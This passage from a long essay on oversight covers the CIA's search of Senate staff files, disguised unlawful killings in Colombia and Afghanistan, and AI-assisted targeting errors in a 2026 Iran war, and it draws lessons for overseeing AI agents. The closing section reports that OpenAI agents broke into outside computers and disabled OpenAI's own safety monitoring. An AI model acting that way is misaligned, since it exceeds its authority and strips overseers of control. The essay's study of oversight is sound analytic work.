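The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read the six million pages at a building the agency leased, on RDINet, a network it had built and maintained. Each party's committee staff had a drive on the network for its files. Feinstein and Leon Panetta, the CIA director in 2009, had agreed in letters that CIA staff would stay out of those drives except to administer the network. But they never signed a formal memorandum, and at each login users saw a warning that they should expect no privacy.

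Panetta had also asked CIA staff to write summaries of the documents they were handing over. The agency considered these summaries privileged and did not intend to share them, but copies reached the committee's staff. In a Senate speech in March 2014, Feinstein said her staff had found the summaries with the CIA's search tool. She also said the summaries contained acknowledgments of wrongdoing that the agency disputed in its official response.

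In January 2014, CIA staff began to suspect that the committee had the summaries. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), two agency lawyers had three technicians look through the Democratic staff's drive three times between January 9 and 12. The lawyers also asked a CIA monitoring team to trace what the Senate staff had done on the network, and told the team that Brennan had ordered the trace. The inspector general found no evidence that he had ordered the work or known of it at the time.

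This small episode resembles the imaginary memo about the telephone company. People inside an agency took an unapproved action and cited an approval that, as far as the inspector general could tell, nobody had given. They may have misunderstood Brennan, who did want to know how the committee had obtained the summaries. The monitoring team apparently did not routinely check such claims with the director's office before starting work.

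Brennan ordered a halt on January 14. The CIA's Office of Security nevertheless ran an investigation, searching the Democratic staff's emails for keywords and reading some of them. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), a single page released that July, says the Office of Security was "unaware" of Brennan's order. The longer report adds that the office had asked Brennan's staff to agree to the investigation and then went ahead without waiting for a reply. Both statements can be true, but leaving out the second makes the office look much less at fault.

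In February the CIA reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible computer crimes. The inspector general concluded that the accusation had no factual basis and that the official who signed it had relied on inaccurate information from colleagues. The three technicians had not been candid in their interviews. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side.

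Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. A CIA spokesman quoted by PBS said the employees had acted without malice and were trying to find out whether there had been a security breach. That is a legitimate concern on a classified network, and the inspector general did not examine what the Senate staff had done. An accountability board appointed by Brennan later recommended no discipline. But even on the CIA's account, the agency had searched the files of the people investigating it and then reported them for a crime on false information.

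### What the committee had, and what the CIA kept

The comparison succeeded largely because the cables survived after the tapes were destroyed. Officers had written the cables to run the program, not to explain it to Congress, and had sent them between the prisons and headquarters, so no one person could easily destroy them all. Without the cables, the committee would have had nothing to check Hayden's description of the tapes against. If an agency deleted an AI agent's logs and kept only a summary, its overseers would likewise have nothing to check the summary against.

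The committee also needed time and cleared staff. Its researchers spent early 2009 to late 2012 reading documents, under the same chairman. When Hayden first briefed the full committee, in September 2006, he allowed only its two staff directors to attend, and he confirmed to a senator that he had recommended keeping other staff out. The briefing listed the techniques without describing them. Bush announced the program to the public hours later, when 117 of the 119 prisoners had already entered CIA custody. A senator with a full schedule could not have found the contradictions alone, even with complete access.

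The CIA controlled nearly everything else. It owned the network, chose which documents went onto the Senate drives and decided whether its employees would talk. The White House withheld about 9,400 more documents while it considered claiming executive privilege, and the committee never received them. The executive branch also decided how much of the summary the public could read. In August 2014 it offered to release 85 percent, and it raised that to 93 percent only after four more months and over 400 requests from the committee.

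In 2015 Congress limited interrogations by all government agencies to the methods in the Army's field manual, writing into law a rule that President Obama had imposed by executive order. The statute gave the intelligence committees no new right to see an agency's original records, or to keep copies where the agency could not search them.

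## Colombia and Afghanistan: unlawful killings recorded as combat

The Senate committee could check the CIA's briefings against interrogators' cables, which described much of what the interrogators had done. That method fails if the original report is false. According to investigators in Colombia and Australia, soldiers unlawfully killed people and reported them as enemies killed in combat. Many of the operations had proper approval, so recording a death as combat made the killing look approved too. Each report seemed normal, and the other witnesses were dead, loyal to the unit or easy to dismiss. Investigators made progress by comparing many reports with one another and with records the soldiers had not written.

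The evidence is strongest for Colombia, where a court has passed sentence. An Australian inquiry found credible information about unlawful killings in Afghanistan, but credible information is a lower standard than criminal proof. A British inquiry into similar allegations has not yet published its findings.

### Colombia's "false positives"

During Colombia's war with the FARC guerrillas, soldiers killed civilians and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call the victims "false positives", because the army called a successful operation a "positive". Typically, a recruiter offered a poor young man work far from home. Soldiers then shot him, dressed the body as a guerrilla, put a weapon beside it and reported a firefight. The scandal broke in 2008, when families from Soacha, a poor city next to Bogotá, found that the army had reported their missing sons as combat deaths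 in a distant province.

Sur's *Falsos positivos de mal en peor*, an article in a Colombian publication, lists leave, bonuses, promotions and trips among the soldiers' rewards. *Boletín 90*, a bulletin from the human rights lawyers' group Comisión Colombiana de Juristas, reports that the first court sentence in the case, in September 2025, also cited institutional incentives and pressure to produce results. These pressures help explain why superiors accepted the reports, since an officer who questioned a kill would have lowered his own unit's score.

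Colombia created a court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), under its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC. In February 2021 the court announced that soldiers had unlawfully killed at least 6,402 people between 2002 and 2008 and presented them as combat deaths (JEP 2021). Prosecutors had reported only 2,248 victims to the court, for a longer period ending in 2014, according to Sur's *Avances en la Jurisdicción de Paz sobre el esclarecimiento de crímenes*.

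The court reached the higher number by comparing reports from different bodies, including the prosecutors and the military justice system. Each source is incomplete. A combat report may give a date, a place and an unidentified body, while a family's complaint gives the name of a son who disappeared that week. Neither shows much alone, but matching them can identify the reported "guerrilla" as the missing civilian. The court also compared sources to establish what individual units had done, as in JEP's *Auto 128* (2021), an order about one battalion.

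In April 2026 the court raised its count to 7,837. Dorado Suaza (2026), in *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837*, reported that the case covers 1990 to 2016. The earlier count covered only 2002–2008, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Colombia One's *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives* attributes the increase to the longer period and further matching of databases, not necessarily to newly discovered crimes. Panza (2026), in *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*, reported that Álvaro Uribe, president from 2002 to 2010, objected that the total includes 18 years in which he did not govern. He is right about the dates, but his objection barely affects the earlier count, since nearly all of 2002–2008 falls within his presidency.

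The court also drew a representative sample of the combat deaths that 19 units on the Caribbean coast had reported between 2002 and 2008. Of the 796 deaths it reviewed, it found that 604, almost 76 percent, were unlawful killings falsely reported as combat deaths, according to JEP (2025). It charged 28 retired soldiers, including several generals. The percentage applies only to those units, not to the whole army. Unlike a list of complaints, the sample could include deaths that nobody had questioned.

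### Planted weapons and standard phrases

In 2016 the head of the Australian army asked for an inquiry into rumors that special forces had committed war crimes in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, led it. His team interviewed 423 witnesses and reviewed more than 20,000 documents and 25,000 images (Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, *Afghanistan Inquiry Report*, 2020). The report set out allegations of 39 unlawful killings, none of them in the heat of battle. Brereton said the inquiry took years mainly because it took time for members of a "closed and compartmentalised community" to become willing to speak honestly.

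Some soldiers carried "throwdowns", items such as pistols, radios and grenades that they could place beside a body before photographing it. Extracts in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Australia/Afghanistan, Inquiry into the Conduct of Australian Defence Forces* describe patrol commanders who ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill. The soldiers then planted throwdowns and made up a cover story for the operational report.

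According to the ICRC extracts, soldiers first used throwdowns to avoid questions when they had legitimately shot someone who turned out to be unarmed. In any secret operation, people who get used to altering the record of lawful acts have a ready way to hide unlawful ones, and a reviewer can no longer tell the two apart.

Brereton also found that the people who wrote the reports used standard phrases, chosen to show that a shooting complied with the rules of engagement (the orders on when soldiers may fire) and to avoid interest from higher headquarters. A reviewer who checked a report only against those rules would therefore have found that it met them.

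Reviewers were also reluctant to look further because they trusted elite soldiers, disliked second-guessing people in danger and tended to dismiss Afghan complaints as Taliban propaganda or attempts to get compensation. According to Lawfare, the military was already concerned before Brereton's appointment that commanders and legal officers at several levels had failed to report or investigate the stories. Brereton recommended that police investigate 36 matters involving 19 people.

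### More bodies than weapons

British special forces raided Afghan compounds at night to capture suspected insurgents, and their reports went to special forces headquarters. Some officers in Britain noticed a pattern while the raids were still going on. The officer in charge of operations at headquarters has given evidence to the public inquiry under the code name N1466.

At a briefing in February 2011, someone reported that nine people had died in one raid and three weapons had been recovered. According to the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N1466's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2*, N1466 accepted that a single result like this could be innocent. For example, soldiers firing at a building might hit more people than were shooting at them. He was alarmed that such results kept recurring. After another raid that month, with four people dead and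 two weapons recovered, the headquarters chief of staff emailed a lawyer to ask whether it was "worth a look".

The reports also repeatedly gave the same account of a killing, in which soldiers sent a captured man back into a building to help search it and shot him when he reached for a hidden weapon. On February 9 a lieutenant colonel wrote that it was "quite incredible" how many captives reached for weapons this way, according to *Who knew what when*, by the British charity Action on Armed Violence (AOAV).

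N1466 found that these results stood out from those of earlier British units doing the same job. He would have expected fewer deaths, because insurgents had learned that men who surrendered often went free after 96 hours and that those who fought usually died. In April he asked two of his officers to go through the unit's reports. One, N2444, counted ten incidents across eight raids in which soldiers had sent a man back inside and then killed him. The other, N1788, counted eleven across nine raids.

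In *Witness Statement*, N2444 (2018) told military police that no single raid stood out and that he saw the pattern only when he viewed the raids together. He suspected that soldiers were arranging situations in which they could kill men the authorities would otherwise soon release. But he also offered an innocent explanation for one raid with few weapons. It might have interrupted a Taliban meeting, where some people would come unarmed to keep a low profile.

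According to N1466, the officers discussed how often the weapon a dead man had supposedly used was a pistol or a grenade, which a soldier could bring in his own kit and leave by the body. A rifle would be much harder to hide. The type of weapon is a better clue than the number of weapons alone, because it relates to how someone might have faked the evidence.

N1788 took a different view, according to the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N1788’s Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2*. He thought the unit was using a search method badly and saw no evidence of crime. He said a high ratio of deaths to weapons did not by itself indicate poor practice. The review had picked out troubling cases, and between any two of them there might have been three or four raids that worried nobody. He also admitted adding to the list a raid in which soldiers did not appear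 to have sent anyone back inside.

He is right about selection, because a list of bad raids cannot show how unusual a unit is without the rest of its raids and those of comparable units. But that was a reason to compare more raids, and headquarters already received the reports it would have needed. Its incident tracker was less useful because it covered only raids that had caused a complaint or some other concern, and did not automatically include killings.

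The warning also weakened as it moved up the chain of command. N2444 had ended his email by saying there was enough to convince him that "we are getting some things wrong right now". N1788 sent the analysis to N1466 in a new email that left this sentence out. The headquarters lawyer advised that no single raid met the legal test for a report to military police, but that the raids together arguably did. He then discussed possible problems with the search method. After a meeting on April 8, the director of special forces ordered a review of that method but did not call in the military police. N1466 went to the military police himself in 2015.

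### How surprising is one unit's record?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose units on similar raids recover eight weapons for every ten people they kill, and never more than one per person. One unit kills three people on each of ten raids, or 30 in all, and recovers 15 weapons. At the usual rate, it would have recovered about 24.

If each dead person had an 80 percent chance of having a weapon, regardless of the others, the chance of recovering 15 or fewer is

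$$\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{30}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{30-k}\approx 0.00023,$$

or about 1 in 4,300. That looks damning, but it depends on treating the 30 deaths as unrelated. People in the same house tend to be alike. In the extreme case, either everyone killed on a raid was armed or nobody was. There are then really only ten observations, and the question is how often at least five raids out of ten would produce no weapons.

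| Assumption | Chance of 15 or fewer weapons |
|---|---|
| 80 percent are normally armed, and each death is independent | About 1 in 4,300 |
| 80 percent are normally armed, but everyone on a raid is alike | About 1 in 30 |
| This unit raids meetings, where only 50 percent are normally armed, and each death is independent | About 57 percent |

The last row matters most because, if the unit had a different kind of target, its record is what one would expect and it should not have been compared with the other units.

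The number of units checked also matters, because an overseer who checks 50 innocent units should expect one or two of them to have a 1-in-30 result by luck. Even the 1-in-4,300 figure is only the probability of seeing so few weapons if the unit was ordinary, not the probability that the unit is innocent. To estimate the probability of guilt, the overseer would also need to know how common unlawful killings are and how often lost weapons, bad record-keeping or unusual targets produce the same figures.

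The figure is therefore not enough to convict anyone, but it can be reason enough to pull the photographs, interview witnesses and check what kind of targets the unit had. Those checks take little work compared with the harm of missing a series of murders. An ordinary figure is not proof of innocence either. If the soldiers in the example had planted nine pistols, they would have reported 24 weapons, and the test would not have flagged them.

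### Where the British inquiry stands

Military police opened Operation Northmoor in 2014. The investigation examined 675 allegations and closed in 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution, according to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*. In 2022 the BBC reported 54 suspicious killings by one unit of the SAS, a British special forces regiment, during a six-month deployment. The Ministry of Defence said the BBC program had reached "unjustified conclusions". That December the government set up the public inquiry, chaired by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave, to cover raids from mid-2010 to mid-2013. Lawyers now count at least 80 suspicious deaths, according to Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Who Dares, Kills?* (2025).

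The inquiry is gathering evidence that the ratio alone could not provide. The Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* (2026) explains that experts in pathology, ballistics, blood patterns and trauma are comparing the written reports of raids with photographs that soldiers took afterwards. The experts first study the images and tracings of them, and only later answer set questions with the soldiers' account in front of them. They then meet to judge how far the images support that account. The inquiry is also checking whether the same weapon appears in photographs from different raids, which would be much harder to explain innocently than a low count of weapons. It also plans to compare the suspect raids with others, including on the number of weapons and the position of wounds, which would partly answer N1788's complaint about selection.

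A former police chief whom the inquiry commissioned to review Northmoor called its closure "inappropriate and premature". His preliminary report made no finding that any killing was unlawful (Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan, *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*). The inquiry held public hearings on the police investigations in October and November 2026. A military police investigator alleged that senior officers had obstructed the investigation and prevented key evidence from being examined (Overton, 2026, *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*, AOAV).

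Most of the SAS personnel the inquiry approached have refused to answer questions, Overton reported in October in *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (2026). That makes the records more important, and investigators have found 10,000 photographs from the raids. In November the inquiry's lead barrister said that newly released images might be evidence of war crimes, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Photographs from UK inquiry appear to show Afghans shot in their beds* (2026). The barrister's statement is not a finding, and the soldiers' lawyers may dispute it.

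The final report may be some way off. In September the inquiry called a hearing about a "significant and unexpected" increase in relevant ministry documents that it had not received (Overton, 2026, *Afghanistan Inquiry into SAS killings calls open hearing*). Forces News put the number of new documents at 97 million. Overton calculated that the inquiry had cost £58 million by then (2026, *£58m and counting*). Even a clear conclusion would not be a conviction, because a public inquiry cannot decide criminal guilt.

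### Looking for patterns in AI operations

The same approach could help an overseer who suspects that officials are relabeling the actions of AI agents. In the case of the agent that broke into a telephone company, a single memo saying the orders covered the company might convince a reviewer. But if the files held 40 such memos, all with the same sentence about scope and dated a day or two after the break-in, the reviewer would have good reason to ask for the original orders.

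Timing may be the most useful of these signs. An overseer could measure the gap between each action and its approval, then compare units. Late approvals can be legitimate in emergencies, so the overseer would need to ask why one unit has so many more emergencies than others with similar work. This comparison requires dates that the unit cannot change.

Identical wording would be weaker evidence of fabrication in reports written with AI than it was in Afghanistan. Honest officials use templates, and an AI writing tool may give many truthful reports the same phrases. A dishonest official could ask the tool for 40 different justifications, each with plausible details that fit the mission. Soldiers had to invent their stories and make sure their comrades repeated them, which probably helps explain why so many reports described a captive with a hidden weapon. Software removes most of that effort,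 so varied reports would offer little reassurance.

Comparing units also gets harder when they all use the same AI model. British officers could see that one unit's results were strange because other units had done the same job with different people. Units that share a model may all make the same mistake, and then none will stand out. An overseer would need another comparison, such as results from before the units adopted the model or from units that use a different one.

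AI systems also produce far more records than soldiers do. With a million logged actions, a trivial difference between two units can look very improbable in a calculation like the one above, so an overseer should consider the size of the difference as well as its improbability. Random audits of AI actions would avoid part of this problem because investigators would examine each case they drew, as with the Colombian court's sample, instead of inferring guilt from a total.

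The most reliable comparisons would use evidence that neither the agent nor its operators produced, such as the telephone company's own network logs. In the British case, some of the strongest early warnings came from outside the unit's reports. Afghan partner forces had refused to go on the unit's raids, and an officer had passed on colleagues' accounts of a policy of killing fighting-age men whether or not they posed a threat. An overseer of an AI operation with few people in it would get fewer warnings of that kind and have more reports to read.

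## The 2026 Iran war: what Congress could learn about the military's use of AI

Two events in the US-Israeli war on Iran show how hard it can be for an overseer to learn what an AI system did, even after a serious mistake. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot.

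Neither event is a proven case of relabeling. Officials had apparently approved the strike in advance, and they called off the boarding. But the public still has no official account of what AI contributed to either one.

### The strike on Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 dead, including 120 children. In July, a letter to the Pentagon from 25 senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cited reports that at least 175 people had died, about 120 of them children. The counts of children nearly match, so most of the uncertainty is about the adults.

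The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. Most public information about how that listing led to the strike comes from unnamed officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. Torpey summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. By 2017, the school apparently had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

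As early as 2019, one analyst recorded that the site seemed to have changed, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database staff used for targeting. According to the press reports cited in the senators' letter, the military reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The government had the correct information for more than six years without using it. The NSA's false reports about its alert list similarly continued because nobody compared two records the agency already had.

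In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than criminal proof. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

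Officials had attached the false label to the school in Minab years before the strike, and no public evidence suggests that anyone kept it there to hide something. On present evidence, the military misidentified the school, and someone seems to have approved it as a target. If the UN mission is right, that approval did not make the strike lawful.

Officials' later statements are more troubling. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. In March President Trump told reporters, "We think it was done by Iran." No public source establishes what anyone had told Trump by then. He later told Fox News he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Even if these statements were deliberately false, they would not be relabeling, because they concern who fired the missiles, not whether anyone had approved the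 strike. They would still be a false official account that the military's own records could contradict.

### What Maven did, and what nobody has explained

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify objects in drone footage. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, also combines intelligence from many sources, helps staff choose targets and supports the command of operations. With its help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. O'Connor puts the total after a month at 13,000.

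According to Bloomberg's sources, staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, using an outdated entry that listed it as a military facility. Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. The officials named three failures: bad intelligence, old satellite imagery and too much trust in Maven. Some users had expected the system to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

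The same strike could have happened without AI, since a wrong database entry can cause a mistake whatever software reads it. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, partly because the databases that should have been used to catch the mistake still had the embassy's old address. AI may have made the error at Minab more likely by giving people less time and more confidence. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies what the military already does.

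Speed is only a partial excuse, however. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra checks, but the senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The school was a fixed building that had been in the database for years, so staff could have looked at a recent image of it before the attack began, more easily than they could have checked a truck spotted during a battle.

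Accounts of the warnings also seem to conflict. The senators cited reports from July that the system had warned that the target intelligence was old and that people had ignored the warnings for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources said in September that users had expected Maven to flag such problems, which suggests that it had not. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the database but not on the screens of the people using Maven. If people saw a warning and dismissed it, the main failure was theirs, but if it never reached them, investigators would need to examine how Palantir and the Pentagon had connected the two systems and trained the users.

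A record of what each user saw could probably settle this, but no public source has quoted one. Public accounts also do not establish whether Maven ranked the school with a trained model or with simple rules, whether a language model summarized the file, or whether anyone who approved the target had looked at an image from the previous several years.

Palantir has since changed the product. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, and that it has already caught some. This may well prevent another mistake, but investigators can examine the system that staff used in February only if the Pentagon kept the old version or detailed records of it.

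### The investigation that stayed inside the Pentagon

The military began its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The newspaper calls the investigation independent, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who ordered it, leads Central Command, which carried out the American strikes. Press reports soon pointed to outdated targeting data. Also in March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what role Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon gave no public answer, saying the investigation was still going on.

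The investigators reportedly submitted their report in April, and senior Pentagon officials then began to review it. On June 19, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the investigation as in its final stages. The administration was still silent on July 1, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

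*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) also reported that on July 13 the 25 senators, all Democrats, gave the Pentagon a week to act. The senators asked for the full, unredacted report, an unclassified public version, a plan to prevent another such strike, and a briefing. According to The Jerusalem Post, CNN also found that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review related to the strike.

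In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by November 26, according to O'Connor. That was almost nine months after the strike and about seven months after the investigators reportedly submitted their report.

Such a document can reasonably take time, since lawyers may have to consider discipline and intelligence officers may need to protect sources while the war continues. Those reasons justify removing passages from a public version, but they are a much weaker explanation for making senators who are allowed to read classified material wait so long. Jack Reed, one of the signers, was the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, yet even his letter relied on press reports for what the investigators had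 found.

The senators' letter discusses databases, staffing, training and "technical safeguards", but never mentions Maven or AI. The Pentagon could meet all four of its demands with a report that explains the outdated entry in detail and covers the software in a paragraph. House Democrats had asked a more useful question in March, but they were in the minority and could not force an answer, because a committee's majority normally controls its subpoenas. O'Connor notes that Republicans suffered defeats in the November midterm elections. If party control of a committee changes in January, its new chair could demand Maven's records directly.

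There were also fewer people inside the military who could have objected. Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 percent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A review might have saved the school, and it would have left a dated record of the questions asked about the target and the answers given.

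### The Chinese ship

The other case became public on September 18, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a story based on four unnamed sources. Other outlets repeated the story but did not confirm it independently.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

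Commanders believed the report. Military planes were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind it. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

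People caught the error late, and the public accounts do not explain why they looked again. If officials always check the underlying intelligence before a boarding, the last safeguard worked, but if someone merely happened to be suspicious, other false reports may have passed unnoticed. There is some reason to worry about this. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. Schuler adds that different military organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, although the Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable.

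The ship is the closest public example of people repeating an AI system's false claim in good faith. The claim was about cargo, not permission, so nobody relabeled anything, but a false claim of permission could spread the same way. If an agent wrote that its orders covered a telephone company, and an officer asked another AI tool to put the agent's notes into the usual format, the next reader would see an ordinary report with no sign of where the claim came from. Australian soldiers' reports from Afghanistan escaped attention partly because they used the expected phrases, and AI can now supply such phrases to someone who isn't trying to deceive anyone.

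A boarding party would at least have discovered the truth when it opened the cargo, but many secret operations include no such check. If an agent copies files from the wrong network and finds something interesting, the people who receive the files may never ask why it entered that network.

CNN said only that the false report came in the spring, so the public learned of it roughly four to six months later. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would probably have protested within hours. Because officials canceled it, nearly everyone who knew about the false report was inside the US military. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

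No public source shows whether the Pentagon told Congress before CNN published the story. The law requires agencies to inform the intelligence committees of any "significant intelligence failure", and a false report that nearly caused an armed boarding of a Chinese ship seems to qualify. But the agency that made the mistake is usually the first to judge how significant it was, and it can easily regard a canceled operation as a success.

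### What the companies can see

The companies that built the systems might be able to fill some of these gaps. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that US defense and intelligence agencies would be able to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud, including in an environment approved for Secret information. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

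Contracts can limit how the military uses a model, and such limits caused a public fight just as the war began. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon canceled the company's contract and turned to OpenAI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted to give every supplier "all the same exact terms", Fortune (2026) reported in March. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department.

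A limit on use is hard to enforce if the supplier cannot see the use. Anthropic can see much of what customers do on its ordinary commercial service. In September it announced that it had stopped an Iran-linked user from using Claude to gather information on US naval forces. Schuler lists Anthropic's findings, including the user's ship-tracking software, searches for satellite images and research into weaknesses in ships' communications equipment.

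Anthropic knew far less about what its own government was doing. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Yet in June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in it, and that a human makes the final decision. The contrast makes technical sense because the questions people type on a classified network, and the answers they receive, stay inside it. The developer normally sees them only if the government lets the developer's employees in. Even an engineer with a Top Secret clearance may not have access to the relevant compartment, and one who does cannot simply tell colleagues at headquarters what happened.

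The right-hand column of this table is partly an inference from how classified networks work, because most of the contracts' detailed terms on access are not public.

| Party | Public position | What it can probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command | People make the final decisions about strikes | Target files, Maven's records and the names of those who approved each target |
| Palantir | There is no evidence that its software was at fault | How Maven works, and any operational records its cleared staff may open |
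| Anthropic | Its chief executive does not know what role Claude had | How Claude behaves in the company's own tests, and little of its classified use |
| Congress | Democrats have asked for the findings and for information on AI | What the Pentagon chooses to send, unless a committee uses a subpoena |

Palantir is better placed than Anthropic. Several former senior officers work for it, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, according to Torpey. The company told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality.

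That may be a good defense under the contract, but it does not address the officials' complaint that people had trusted Maven to do something it did not do. The software could have encouraged that trust even if it worked exactly as designed. Palantir later added a check for inconsistencies, which shows that such a check was possible, but not that leaving it out had been negligent. While the only full investigation remains secret, outsiders cannot judge a claim that no evidence exists.

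In March Cooper said that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and that humans would always decide what to shoot. The commanders' position is probably true, but a human's approval is informative only if one knows what that person examined. Attorney General Ashcroft certified Stellar Wind for more than two years without fully understanding what the NSA collected. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target, which makes meaningful human control harder. A log that contains only a name and a time would show that someone approved the school as a target, but not whether that person had any real chance of noticing the playground.

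The government sometimes discloses more when it has a reason to. In a federal lawsuit in June, the administration defended a data center belonging to Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration argued its case by revealing that the military had used Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran. The disclosure suggests that the use of a particular model was not too sensitive to reveal, though it does not connect Grok to Minab. The Pentagon had not publicly answered the House Democrats' question about which AI tools helped identify the school.

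### The October letter on AI records

In late October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, asked the White House for a closed briefing by November 11. They wanted to know how it preserved AI prompts and responses (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They also asked about supplier contracts, data access controls, and past chatbot incidents.

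The letter was addressed to Trump and was mainly about his own use of AI. He had reportedly spent hours talking to Grok in December 2025 and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Raskin and Garcia cited Minab and the Chinese ship as further examples of misuse. They wrote that Americans had a right to know whether the military had killed schoolchildren on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot".

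That wording is risky because the Pentagon could truthfully deny the letter's version of events without revealing anything about Maven. A chatbot did mislead the analyst in the ship case, but the reports about Minab describe a targeting platform that worked from an outdated database, and there is no public evidence that a chatbot advised anyone to strike the school. An overseer would do better to ask which software handled the target at each step, from database entry to final approval, and what it displayed.

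The two representatives argued that the conversations Trump and White House staff have with AI belong to the public under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. Even if they are right, that law would not cover most of the records that matter here, because the Pentagon's files fall under a different statute, the Federal Records Act.

The National Archives advises agencies to keep AI exchanges as records when officials rely on them for a decision or use them to conduct official business. The analyst's questions about the Chinese ship should therefore count as records. But as Wilkinson explains, each agency decides when a convenient personal tool has become a source of official records. The ship report looked like any other, so a records officer who filed it would have had no particular reason to ask for the AI conversation behind it.

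## AI agents that went beyond their instructions in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' computers and disabled some of OpenAI's own safety monitoring. OpenAI published reports on these incidents and let outsiders study many of the agents' transcripts, which a secret service would be unlikely to do. The public therefore knows much more about what these agents did than about what Maven did in the Iran war.

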